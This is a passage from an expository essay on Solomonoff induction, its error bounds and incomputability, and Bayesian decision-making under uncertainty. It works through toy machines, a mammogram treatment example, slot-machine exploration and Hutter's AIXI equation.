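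He applies this to a 2025 experiment in which Chris Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of neural networks at random and looked at which functions the networks computed. Functions that a standard compression algorithm could describe briefly came up much more often than others, roughly in line with $2^{-K}$ if the compressed length is used as an estimate of $K$. The researchers saw a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may help explain why such networks generalise well, but he thinks it identifies a preference for one kind of simplicity, and that researchers still have to work out which kinds of data that preference suits.

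## Can one set of hypotheses cover every predictable world?

Laplace's rule can't learn the sequence 01010101… After each complete 01 pair, the sequence contains as many 1s as 0s, so the rule gives the next bit a 50% chance of being a 1. Its hypotheses are coins with a fixed bias, and none of them predicts alternation. We could add "0 and 1 alternate" to the model class, but then a sequence that repeats 011 would cause the same problem. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a model class that should never need another addition. It contains every way a computer could generate a sequence, and Bayes' rule adjusts their weights as the data arrive. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, gave the proposal a rigorous form around 1970.

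### Every program is a hypothesis

The proposal needs a precise definition of a computer, which Alan Turing had supplied in 1936. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* describes a version of his *Turing machine* with three tapes of 0s and 1s, for input, scratch work and output. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. At each step, its state and the bits in front of it determine what it writes, which tapes it moves and which state it enters next. Nobody has found a step-by-step calculation that no such machine can do, and the Church–Turing thesis is that none exists.

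Working with bits is no real restriction either. *Solomonoff induction: Intro Dialogue*, from the website Arbital, describes a robot whose webcam records 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at 32 bits each, 60 times a second. The robot's view of a sunrise is a single binary sequence that grows by about 4 billion bits a second.

A hypothesis about such a sequence is a *probability measure*. It gives every finite string $x$ a probability $\mu(x)$ that the sequence begins with $x$. The empty string has probability 1, and since either a 0 or a 1 must follow $x$,

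$$\mu(x) = \mu(x0) + \mu(x1).$$

The measure is *computable* if some program can work out $\mu(x)$ for any $x$ as accurately as we like. A fair coin gives every string of length $n$ a probability of $2^{-n}$, which is easy to compute. The hypothesis "these are the binary digits of π" is computable too. It gives probability 1 to every string that π begins with and 0 to all others.

We can list the computable measures, though not all measures, since the possible biases of a coin alone fill an interval. Each computable measure has at least one program, and a program is a finite string of bits, so going through the strings in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) eventually reaches every program. Each computable measure can therefore have a positive weight, for instance $2^{-K(\mu)}$, in a single mixture. By the consistency theorem, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities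 with probability one, whichever of these measures generates the data.

The only assumption left is that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think this a very weak one in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, since every physical system we know of seems to qualify. Sterkenburg quotes a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature need not be "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". But the mixture can cope with some incomputable sources. Suppose that no program can produce the digits of a coin's bias. This coin is not in the model class, yet Laplace's rule learns to predict it, and Laplace's rule is a short program. On any sequence of tosses, the mixture's total log loss is at most a few bits more than that of Laplace's rule, plus a constant for the choice of computer. The same goes for any other program that makes predictions, so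 if some program predicts a world well, the mixture does too. (This is a bound on total loss. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture need not converge on every single sequence on which some program converges.)

### A computer fed with coin tosses

Solomonoff also described his predictor without measures or weights. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly and feeds the results into a universal computer as its program. The predictor gives $x$ the probability that the computer's output begins with $x$. The computer has to be a *monotone machine*, which reads its input in one direction only and can't change a bit it has printed.

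Take a toy machine that knows five programs:

| Input begins with | What the machine does | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | prints 010101… for ever | 1/4 |
| 01 | prints 0s for ever | 1/4 |
| 10 | copies the rest of its input to the output | 1/4 |
| 110 | prints 010, then computes for ever without printing | 1/8 |
| 111 | repeats 011 for ever | 1/8 |

Suppose the output is 0101. The next table gives, for each program, the probability that it is running *and* has printed the bits so far.

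| Output so far | Alternate | All 0s | Copy | Fall silent | Repeat 011 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 9/16 |
| 010 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0 | 13/32 |
| 0101 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 17/64 |

A program is ruled out when it prints a wrong bit. The copying program is never ruled out, but its weight halves with every bit, because each coin toss after the 10 has a probability of only 1/2 of matching the observed bit. It therefore serves as the hypothesis of a fair coin, even though the machine itself is deterministic. After 0101, the alternating program has 16/17 of the total weight, and the next bit is a 0 with probability 33/34, or 97%.

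Counting inputs gives the same result. Of the 64 possible series of six tosses, 16 begin with 00 and one is 100101, so 17 out of 64 lead to 0101. A short program counts for more because more series begin with it. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a justification of Occam's razor, because giving all inputs equal weight ends up favouring short programs.

A universal machine has an opening string for every monotone machine, and after reading it treats the rest of its input as that machine would. Write $\ell(p)$ for the length of a program $p$. The probability that the output begins with $x$ is then

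$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum is over the programs that print $x$, each cut off at the last bit the machine had to read. This agrees with a mixture weighted by $2^{-K}$ up to a constant factor, provided the mixture also has room for programs that fall silent. Dominance holds for $M$ too: as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows, a machine built for one kind of sequence can beat it by at most the length of that machine's opening string, in bits.

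### How many errors?

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that $M$ learns fast if the source has a short program. Let a computable measure $\mu$ generate the data, and write $x_{<t}$ for the bits before the $t$-th. At each step, square the errors in the probabilities of a 0 and of a 1, and add the two. Up to a constant that depends on the reference computer, the expected total over the whole infinite sequence satisfies

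$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \big(M(b \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(b \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

(Legg counts only the error for one of the two bits, so his bound is half as large.) The proof relies on dominance. For any predictor, the expected squared errors add up to no more than its expected extra log loss compared with $\mu$, in natural logarithms. For $M$, dominance limits this extra loss to $K(\mu) \ln 2$.

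Using the programming language C as the reference gives a rough number. Legg's program for printing 1s for ever has 28 characters, or 224 bits, and he estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. If it takes 2,240 bits, the total error on π is at most about 1,553. Each time the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of 50% or less, it adds at least 0.5 to the total error, so this can happen at most about 3,100 times in the infinite sequence.

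Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats the same picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The limit on the total error is then about 693,000, but nearly all of the error occurs during the first showing. After $n$ bits of data $x$, a second bound limits the remaining error to about $(K(\mu \mid x) + K(n)) \ln 2$, where $K(\mu \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the source $\mu$ given $x$. Once $x$ contains the whole picture, this program is short because it only has to copy the picture from $x$. If the future is nothing like the past, the data don't help and $K(\mu \mid x)$ stays large.

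$M$ also has an odd property. After $n$ 1s in a row, it gives a 0 a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, which is higher when $n$ is a simple number. Both probabilities are tiny, but $M$ gives a non-black raven a higher probability after 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093, because "a million 1s, then a 0" has a shorter program.

A more serious limitation appears when only part of the data is predictable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, describe a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule for telling them apart is simple, but a realistic account of which films will turn up is complex, and Solomonoff's bound grows with the complexity of both. Their simplest case is a sequence in which every bit appears twice, such as 001100001100…, so that only the second bit of each pair is predictable.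 If no program generates the first bits, $K$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown earlier that the error on the second bits still goes to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that it can shrink so slowly that the errors add up to infinity. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but its bound grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. For classification rules that run within a fixed time limit, they get a bound that grows only polynomially.

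They apply this to two people who watch the sunrise every day, one of whom also gets a daily stream of bits from a black box. Both become increasingly sure that the sun will rise tomorrow. But the probabilities that the second person gives each day to the sun not rising can add up to infinity, so she may come to expect that the sun will someday fail to rise. No program can produce a stream that has this effect, and a source with a computable measure has zero probability of producing one.

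### Models with adjustable parameters

Many statistical models have parameters that vary continuously, as the connection strengths in a neural network do. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) compare $M$ with a Bayesian who spreads prior weight over the parameters of such a model. They focus on *singular* models, which include those where many parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. For example, let a coin's chance of heads be $\tfrac12 + ab$, where $a$ and $b$ each range from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$. The coin is fair whenever $a$ or $b$ is zero, whatever the value of the other.

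With an ordinary model, a Bayesian loses about half a bit per parameter each time the data doubles, as with the coin of unknown bias. For singular models, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved that the *learning coefficient*, $\lambda$, replaces half the number of parameters. With two parameters we would expect $\lambda = 1$, but for the fair coin with $a$ and $b$ it is only 1/2. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million tosses is then about 10 bits instead of 20, and a slowly growing correction reduces it by a few more.

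Troiani and Murfet show that $M$ does at least as well, up to a constant. They construct a machine that turns random input into simulated data. It uses some input bits to choose a small region of the parameter space, each with its prior probability, and others to print an observation from the model at the region's centre. The regions shrink fast enough that rounding to the centre changes the natural logarithm of the probability by at most $1/t^2$ at step $t$. These changes total at most $\pi^2/6$, so for any data the machine's probability is within a factor of 5.2 of the exact Bayesian average. $M$ includes this machine, so its total log loss exceeds that of the Bayesian average by at most the length of the machine's opening string plus about 2.4 bits.

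So the length of a program and the learning coefficient, which researchers have used as separate measures of a model's simplicity, both enter the bound. The program length adds a fixed amount, and the learning coefficient sets how fast the bound grows. But this is only an upper bound, and $M$ may do far better by using some other program. The theorem also applies only to exact averaging over parameters, so it doesn't establish whether a *trained* network predicts as $M$ would.

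### Putnam's sequence

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. The argument shows that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any program that gives probabilities for the next bit, we can build a sequence that it never learns to predict. At each step, we give the program the bits so far and choose a next bit to which it assigns a probability of 50% or less. The resulting sequence is computable, since another program can run the predictor and choose the bits.

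We can build a Putnam sequence for Laplace's rule, choosing 0 when there is a tie. The first prediction is a tie, so the sequence starts with 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of only 1/3, so the next bit is 1. That makes another tie, and the pattern repeats as 010101… A better predictor would learn to predict this sequence, but it would have its own Putnam sequence. Legg points out that the program for a Putnam sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence.

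The mixture over all computable measures learns every computable sequence, so no program can compute the mixture. The difficulty is in listing the hypotheses. Going through all programs is easy, but many of them don't define a measure, often because they get stuck in an endless calculation. To leave these out, we would have to know which programs get stuck, and Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case.

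Legg shows that a program can at least learn every sequence that has a program of up to $n$ bits, if we build in the number $h$ of those programs that go on printing for ever. The predictor runs all the programs side by side and waits until $h$ of them have printed enough bits. Eventually only the programs that never stop printing pass this test, and the predictor can follow one that matches the data. Writing down $h$ takes about $n$ bits, so the predictor is about as long as the longest of these programs. Legg proves that a much shorter predictor can't learn all the sequences.

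He also shows, more encouragingly, that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the $n$-th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. After $n$ bits, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and predicts from the first one, in a fixed order, that matches the data. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, $2^{100}$ steps take about 40,000 years, so a sequence that is too slow for this predictor is too slow for anyone to generate at length. This makes Putnam's argument much less of a problem in practice. Unfortunately, the predictor is even slower than the programs that generate the sequences it learns. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes conditions under which prediction would be efficient, mainly that there is a feasible way to estimate Kolmogorov complexity when programs have limited running time.

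### Programs that fall silent

Since nobody can remove the programs that get stuck, Levin kept them. The price is that the probabilities no longer add up. In the toy machine, the output 010 has a probability of 26/64, but 0100 has 1/64 and 0101 has 17/64, which makes only 18/64. The missing 8/64 belongs to the program that prints 010 and then nothing more. An assignment of this kind is a *semimeasure*, for which

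$$\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1),$$

and the empty string may have a probability below one.

We can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding a program's share to the total whenever it prints $x$. The estimate never falls and approaches $M(x)$, but we never know how far below $M(x)$ it still is. Functions that can be approximated this way are called *lower semicomputable*. Every monotone machine defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and a program can list all the machines, including those that get stuck. It can therefore approximate their mixture from below too, so the mixture belongs to its own model class. The mixture of all computable measures, by contrast, is not computable. Putnam's construction fails here because it requires computing which bit is less probable, and we can't determine that from two lower bounds that may both still rise.

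But a prediction is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and when both numbers are rising their ratio can go either way. Suppose the toy machine has printed 010, and we want to know how likely a 1 is. If we have only found the copying program so far, the estimate is 50%. Then we find the program that falls silent, which adds to $M(010)$ but not to $M(0101)$, and the estimate drops to 10%. When we find the alternating program, it jumps to 65%. (Solomonoff also suggested dividing by $M(x0) + M(x1)$ instead, which gives 94%. That restores a proper measure, but we can no longer approximate it from below.)

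Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call such a quantity *limit computable* and compare the procedure to an "anytime algorithm". We can stop the procedure at any time and get a preliminary answer, which will be close to the correct one if the procedure has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

Sterkenburg proves that the predictions are this hard to compute. Suppose we could approximate them from below. We could then feed the predictor 1s until the approximation shows that it gives another 1 a probability above 50%. This must happen eventually, because the predictor learns every computable sequence, including endless 1s. We would then feed it a 0, return to 1s until the approximation shows this again, and repeat. This procedure would compute a sequence in which the predictor gives the next bit a probability below 50% infinitely often, contradicting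 the premise that it learns every computable sequence.

### An ideal to approximate?

In their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write that Solomonoff's method "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Solomonoff said in 1997 that it could serve as a "gold standard" even though it is incomputable. Rathmanner and Hutter agree, and compare it to perfect chess. A program that searched every line of play to the end would never make a mistake, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Real chess programs search a small fraction of the lines and estimate the rest, and one of them, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997.

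The Arbital dialogue compares Solomonoff's work on learning to Claude Shannon's work on chess. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Shannon described how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power. It took another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion, but Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what the machine had to do.

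Sterkenburg draws the opposite conclusion. Putnam's two conditions for a universal method are that it learns every computable pattern and that it is itself computable. If both are required, the theorems show that no universal method exists, and nearly meeting one of them isn't enough. If we drop the second, we don't need semimeasures at all, because the plain mixture over computable measures already learns every computable pattern and its probabilities sum to 1. Stopping the approximation of $M$ at some point, as anyone who wants a prediction must, doesn't help either. If a program determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on Putnam's sequence.

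The comparison with chess is weakest here, because the full search of a chess game is finite and a fast enough computer would finish it and play perfectly, while no finite amount of computing makes an approximation of $M$ universal. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that in practice there is little difference between a calculation that would outlast the universe and one that never ends. That's fair in practice, and Legg's result about time supports them, since nobody will meet the sequences that a large enough approximation would miss. But they praise $M$ because it learns everything, and a method that runs on a real computer doesn't have this property.

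Troiani and Murfet use $M$ to work out how much any program could gain over it. $M$ is much less useful for choosing between programs. Sterkenburg observes that for any predictor we can actually run, someone could pick a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation of $M$. Programmers learned from Shannon's formula to search deeper and judge positions better. The corresponding lesson from Solomonoff's formula is to run more programs for longer, but when time is limited, the hard part is knowing which ones to run first.

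## How does an agent act when it is unsure which environment it is in?

Solomonoff's predictor only observes and predicts, whereas a doctor also has to act, and his actions affect what he learns. If he doesn't order a second mammogram, he has no second result to update on. Hutter's AIXI chooses its actions by a method that also works in a case as simple as the mammogram example, with its two hypotheses.

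### Actions, observations and rewards

In the standard model, the agent takes an action in each round, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent is a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending data over a network, and observes through cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

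The *history* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that specifies the next action for every possible history, including histories that never occur.

An environment is a hypothesis about the responses to an agent's actions. In round $t$, the agent takes action $a_t$ and receives a response $x_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward. Given the history $H$ before that round, the environment $\nu$ assigns each possible response a probability $\nu(x_t \mid H, a_t)$. Multiplying these probabilities over rounds 1 to $t$ gives $\nu(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$, the probability of the whole series of responses if the agent takes the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_t$. Later actions can't change the probabilities of earlier responses, but a response may depend on anything that has happened so far, as when an opponent retaliates for a move made many rounds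 earlier.

### Learning from effects, not from choices

Suppose a doctor hears that a colleague has examined a patient and ordered a biopsy. The order is evidence of cancer, because the colleague is more likely to order one for a patient who has it. If the doctor orders the biopsy himself, his order is not further evidence, since he based it on what he already knew, but the result is.

The mathematics works out the same way. If the agent follows a policy $\pi$ in the environment $\nu$, the probability of a history is

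$$\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid H_k)\; \nu(x_k \mid H_k, a_k),$$

where $H_k$ is the history before round $k$. The policy depends only on the history, so the factors for the agent's own actions are the same in every environment. They cancel when we apply Bayes' rule, and the posterior weight is

$$w(\nu \mid H) = \frac{w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})}{\sum_\rho w_\rho\, \rho(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})}.$$

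*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows what goes wrong when the factors don't cancel. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens the right box. A program that has learned from many recordings of this can correctly predict that if the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

Suppose the program now chooses a box itself, without being told where the prize is. It has seen the expert open each box half the time, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, even though the correct probability is still 1/2. If the box contains a frog, the program has observed something to which it gave a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't be applied.

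The remedy is to treat the program's own action as an intervention, which means leaving out the factor for how likely the expert was to take that action. This gives the formula for $w(\nu \mid H)$ above. Ortega and colleagues think the same mistake can affect language models. In their imagined example, a fast-food chatbot wrongly tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own statement as evidence that they are.

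All this assumes that the agent and the environment are separate, so that the environment contains no other information about how the agent will choose. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, say this is accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world. One of their examples is a harmful parasite that makes people fond of cats. Suppose you are offered a kitten to stroke, which you would enjoy, but people with the parasite are more likely to accept. Under *evidential* decision theory, accepting is evidence that you have the parasite, so you should decline. *Causal* decision theory recommends accepting, because stroking a kitten can't give you the parasite. The two theories agree when agent and environment are separate, as the rest of this section assumes.

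### Planning in a mixture

An agent that is unsure of its environment can average the candidates, just as a predictor does:

$$\xi(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}).$$

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) proves that this mixture is itself an environment. The sum of $\xi(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$ over all possible last responses $x_t$ is the weighted average of the same sums for each environment $\nu$ in the mixture. Each of those sums is $\nu(x_{1:t-1} \mid a_{1:t-1})$, so their weighted average is $\xi(x_{1:t-1} \mid a_{1:t-1})$, which does not depend on the last action $a_t$.

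Any method for planning in a known environment also works for an unknown one when applied to the mixture. The agent doesn't need a separate procedure for learning. For a woman in the textbook screening programme, the mixture gives a first mammogram a 10.3% chance of being positive. If it is positive, the chance of a second positive rises to 15.1%, even if the two results are independent given her true state of health. A planner who uses these numbers already accounts for what he would learn from the first result.

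The policy with the highest expected reward in the mixture is the *Bayes-optimal policy*.

### Test, treat or leave alone?

To choose between treating the woman and leaving her alone, the doctor needs to know how bad each outcome is. Take these invented losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

| | Cancer | Healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 20 | 10 |
| Leave alone | 100 | 0 |

If the probability of cancer is $p$, treatment has an expected loss of $20p + 10(1-p)$, and leaving her alone has an expected loss of $100p$. Treatment is better when $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. Hutter gives the general formula for such thresholds in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*. Here the threshold is the harm of treating a healthy woman (10) divided by the sum of that harm and the extra harm of not treating a sick one ($100 - 20 = 80$).

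The next table gives the expected losses after each series of results, assuming the second mammogram is independent of the first given her state of health.

| Results so far | How often | Cancer | Loss if treated | Loss if left alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 100% | 1% | 10.10 | 1.00 |
| negative | 89.7% | 0.22% | 10.02 | 0.22 |
| positive | 10.3% | 7.8% | 10.78 | 7.76 |
| positive, negative | 8.8% | 1.8% | 10.18 | 1.83 |
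| positive, positive | 1.6% | 41% | 14.12 | 41.23 |

Without a test, the doctor should leave the patient alone, at an expected loss of 1.00. If he can order only one mammogram, he should leave her alone whatever the result, and the expected loss is still $0.103 \times 7.76 + 0.897 \times 0.22 \approx 1.00$. A positive result raises the probability of cancer almost eightfold, but the test does not reduce his expected loss because neither result changes what he does.

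Two positives do change the decision, so suppose he can repeat the test. We work backwards from the last decision. After two positives, the best he can do is treat (14.12), and after a positive and a negative it is to leave her alone (1.83). A repeat after one positive therefore has an expected loss of

$$0.151 \times 14.12 + 0.849 \times 1.83 = 3.68,$$

compared with 7.76 for leaving her alone straight away. Going back one more step, the plan "test, repeat if positive, treat if positive again" has an expected loss of $0.103 \times 3.68 + 0.897 \times 0.22$, or about 0.58. The first mammogram, worthless by itself, is now part of a plan that saves 0.42. The plan uses 1.1 tests per woman on average, so it is worth following as long as the cost or discomfort of a test is below about 0.38 on the same scale.

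After two positive tests, the woman is still more likely to be healthy (59%) than to have cancer (41%), but the doctor should treat her anyway. If he acted only on the most probable hypothesis, he would leave her untreated, and his expected loss would be 41 instead of 14. Keeping only the most probable hypothesis can harm decisions even more than predictions, because the wrong action may do the most damage if a less probable hypothesis is true.

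The value of a test also depends on the evidence the doctor already has. A single positive from the Swedish mammogram, after which about 25% of women had cancer, would justify treatment at these losses. A repeat mammogram can also be worthless if false alarms tend to recur in the same women. If it still catches 80% of cancers, but more than 54% of the healthy women with one false alarm would have another, a second positive can't raise the probability of cancer above 1/9.

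No test could save more than 0.80 on average, because even a doctor who knew the truth would lose 0.20 per woman by treating only the 1% with cancer, at a loss of 20 each. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows more generally that the best expected reward in the mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the best expected rewards in the separate environments. The difference is the expected reward lost by not knowing which environment is the true one.

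### Can free information do harm?

In this example, a free test either helped the agent or made no difference. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free test can never be harmful, as judged by the agent's own expectations before the test. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Ramsey and Hosiasson were trying to explain why it is better to act on probabilities based on more evidence, even though probabilities based on less evidence can be just as correct.

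The proof swaps the order of two operations. Let $L(a,h)$ be the loss from action $a$ if hypothesis $h$ is true, and write

$$g(E, a) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(E \mid h)\,L(a, h)$$

for the part of that action's expected loss that comes from cases with the result $E$. Someone who decides before the test has to choose one action for all results, while someone who decides afterwards can choose the best action for each. So

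$$\sum_E \min_a g(E,a) \;\le\; \min_a \sum_E g(E,a).$$

The two sides are equal if the same action is best for every result, as with one mammogram. With two mammograms, the whole difference comes from women who test positive twice. They contribute 0.64 to the expected loss if the doctor does not treat them and 0.22 if he does.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the theorem's assumptions. The test must not change the thing it tests. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also expect to update by conditionalization and then choose the best action. The doctor who would move to 80% after a single positive mammogram would not be updating by conditionalization. He would treat every woman who tested positive. By his present probabilities, this would raise the expected loss from 1.00 to 1.31, so he would do better to refuse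 the test even though it is free.

The theorem can also fail if an agent counts its own actions as evidence. In *Newcomb's problem*, a transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the money is there. Skyrms imagines offering her a free look inside first. Whatever she saw, she would then take both boxes. Being someone who takes both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she turns down the look. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't hold for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as a single probability.

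### Expectimax and exploration

The calculation for the mammograms works for any number of rounds. Let $V(H)$ be the highest total reward that the agent can expect from now on, given the history $H$. After the last round it is zero, and before that

$$V(H) = \max_a \sum_x \xi(x \mid H, a)\,\big[\,r + V(Hax)\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in the response $x$, and $Hax$ is the history with the new action and response added. The agent picks the best action, averages over the responses to it, picks the best next action for each response, and so on to the end. The name for this alternation of maximising and averaging is *expectimax*. It takes an enormous amount of computation: with ten actions and ten possible responses, there are $10^{20}$ ways for the next ten rounds to go, so practical programs search only part of the tree.

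Expectimax also settles when an agent should try something new. Suppose a player has two slot machines. The first pays €1 half the time. The second is new to her. It pays €1 either on every pull or never, and she gives "every pull" a weight of 40%. With one pull left, she should use the first machine, which pays 50 cents on average against 40. With two pulls left, she can try the new machine and then stay with it if it pays, or go back to the old one if it doesn't:

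$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.10.$$

Using the old machine twice would pay only €1.00 on average, so she tries the new machine, even though its expected payout on that pull is lower.

With $m$ pulls left, the new machine is worth trying if the hypothesis "every pull" has a weight above $1/(m+1)$. That threshold is 10% with nine pulls left and 1% with 99. The player needs no added bonus for curiosity, because the expected reward already includes the value of using what she learns from the first pull on all the others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with methods that reward an agent for novelty, which can keep it exploring things that have no bearing on its reward. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops when it is sure enough.

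Statisticians studied such choices long before AIXI, calling them *multi-armed bandits*. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) starts the history with William Thompson, who in 1933 asked how to divide patients between two treatments with unknown success rates so that fewer would get the worse one. A doctor who always gives the treatment that looks better so far may never find out that the other one works. Richard Bellman showed in 1956 that working backwards solves the Bayesian version exactly, but according to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), the exact solution usually takes too much computation to be practical.

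John Gittins found an important exception in 1979. Suppose the game never ends, but a euro counts 10% less for each round the player has to wait for it. A machine's *Gittins index* is the amount that a machine with a fixed payout would have to pay per pull to be equally attractive. The new machine, which has a 40% chance of always paying, has an index of 87 cents. The player can calculate each machine's index separately, and the optimal policy is always to pull the machine with the highest index. In a course quoted in *The Gittins Index* (2025), Tor Lattimore called this the "miraculous case", because in most other problems the optimal policy is too hard to compute.

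In a richer environment, an action changes the situation as well as revealing something about it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a way to account for both effects by treating the agent's current beliefs as part of the situation. A chess player's position would then include both the pieces on the board and the weight she gives to the hypothesis that her opponent is reckless. The probabilities of the extended positions that could follow each move are known, so learning becomes a planning problem.

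### The AIXI equation

For a known environment, expectimax gives the best possible policy. Hutter's idea, as he explains it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), was to replace the known environment with a version of Solomonoff's mixture that takes actions into account. The hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print the environment's responses. With a fixed last round $m$, the action in round $t$ is

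$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \,[\,r_t + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $U$ is a universal computer, and a program $q$ of $\ell(q)$ bits has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, as in Solomonoff's predictor.
- The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that print exactly the responses $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ when they read the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_m$. The responses before round $t$ have already happened, and the later ones belong to one imagined future.
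- $r_t + \cdots + r_m$ is the total reward in that future.
- The alternating sums and maxima are expectimax. Each sum runs over the possible responses in one round, and each maximum over the possible actions.
- "$\arg\max$" means that the agent takes the action for which the rest of the expression is largest. After the response it repeats the calculation with the longer history.

The last sum in the equation applies Bayes' rule implicitly. It excludes every program that would have printed anything other than the actual history, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Dividing these weights by their total would give the posterior weights, but it wouldn't change which action is best, because it would scale every action's expected reward by the same factor.

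In a toy version, the agent has two buttons, and its environment is one of three programs. The first is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the left button. The other two are 3 bits long. The second gives the same reward for pressing right, and the third gives it for left in odd rounds and right in even rounds. In round 1 the agent presses left and gets a reward, which rules out the second program. If round 2 is the last, pressing left has a weighted reward of 1/4, from the first program, and pressing right has one of 1/8, from the third. Dividing by the remaining weight of 3/8 gives expected rewards of 2/3 and 1/3, so the agent presses left.

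Every program in the equation is deterministic, but the agent can also handle environments that involve chance. Veness and colleagues give an equivalent form in which the last sum is $\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$, taken over a class that includes every environment with computable probabilities.

Hutter calls the theory free of adjustable parameters, apart from the horizon and what he regards as unimportant details. But the choice of horizon can determine whether the agent carries out its own plans. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that always looks the same number of rounds ahead, like that of Veness and colleagues, can keep changing its mind. Imagine a pot of money that grows by €1 a day and that the agent may take once. If the agent always looks one day ahead, it prefers each day to wait until the next, so it never takes the money. An agent with a fixed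 last day plans to take the pot on that day and does so. An agent that values a euro 10% less for each day it must wait plans to take the pot when it reaches about €9, and also does so.

Some programs also stop producing output before the last round. The equation above omits them, which has the same effect as assigning that future a total reward of zero. Researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that interpreting it as complete ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. The two interpretations can lead to different values if the agent cares about something other than a sum of rewards, such as the whole course of its history.

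### In what sense is AIXI optimal?

In 2003 Hutter claimed there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He conjectured that no program could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer rounds than AIXI. He had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

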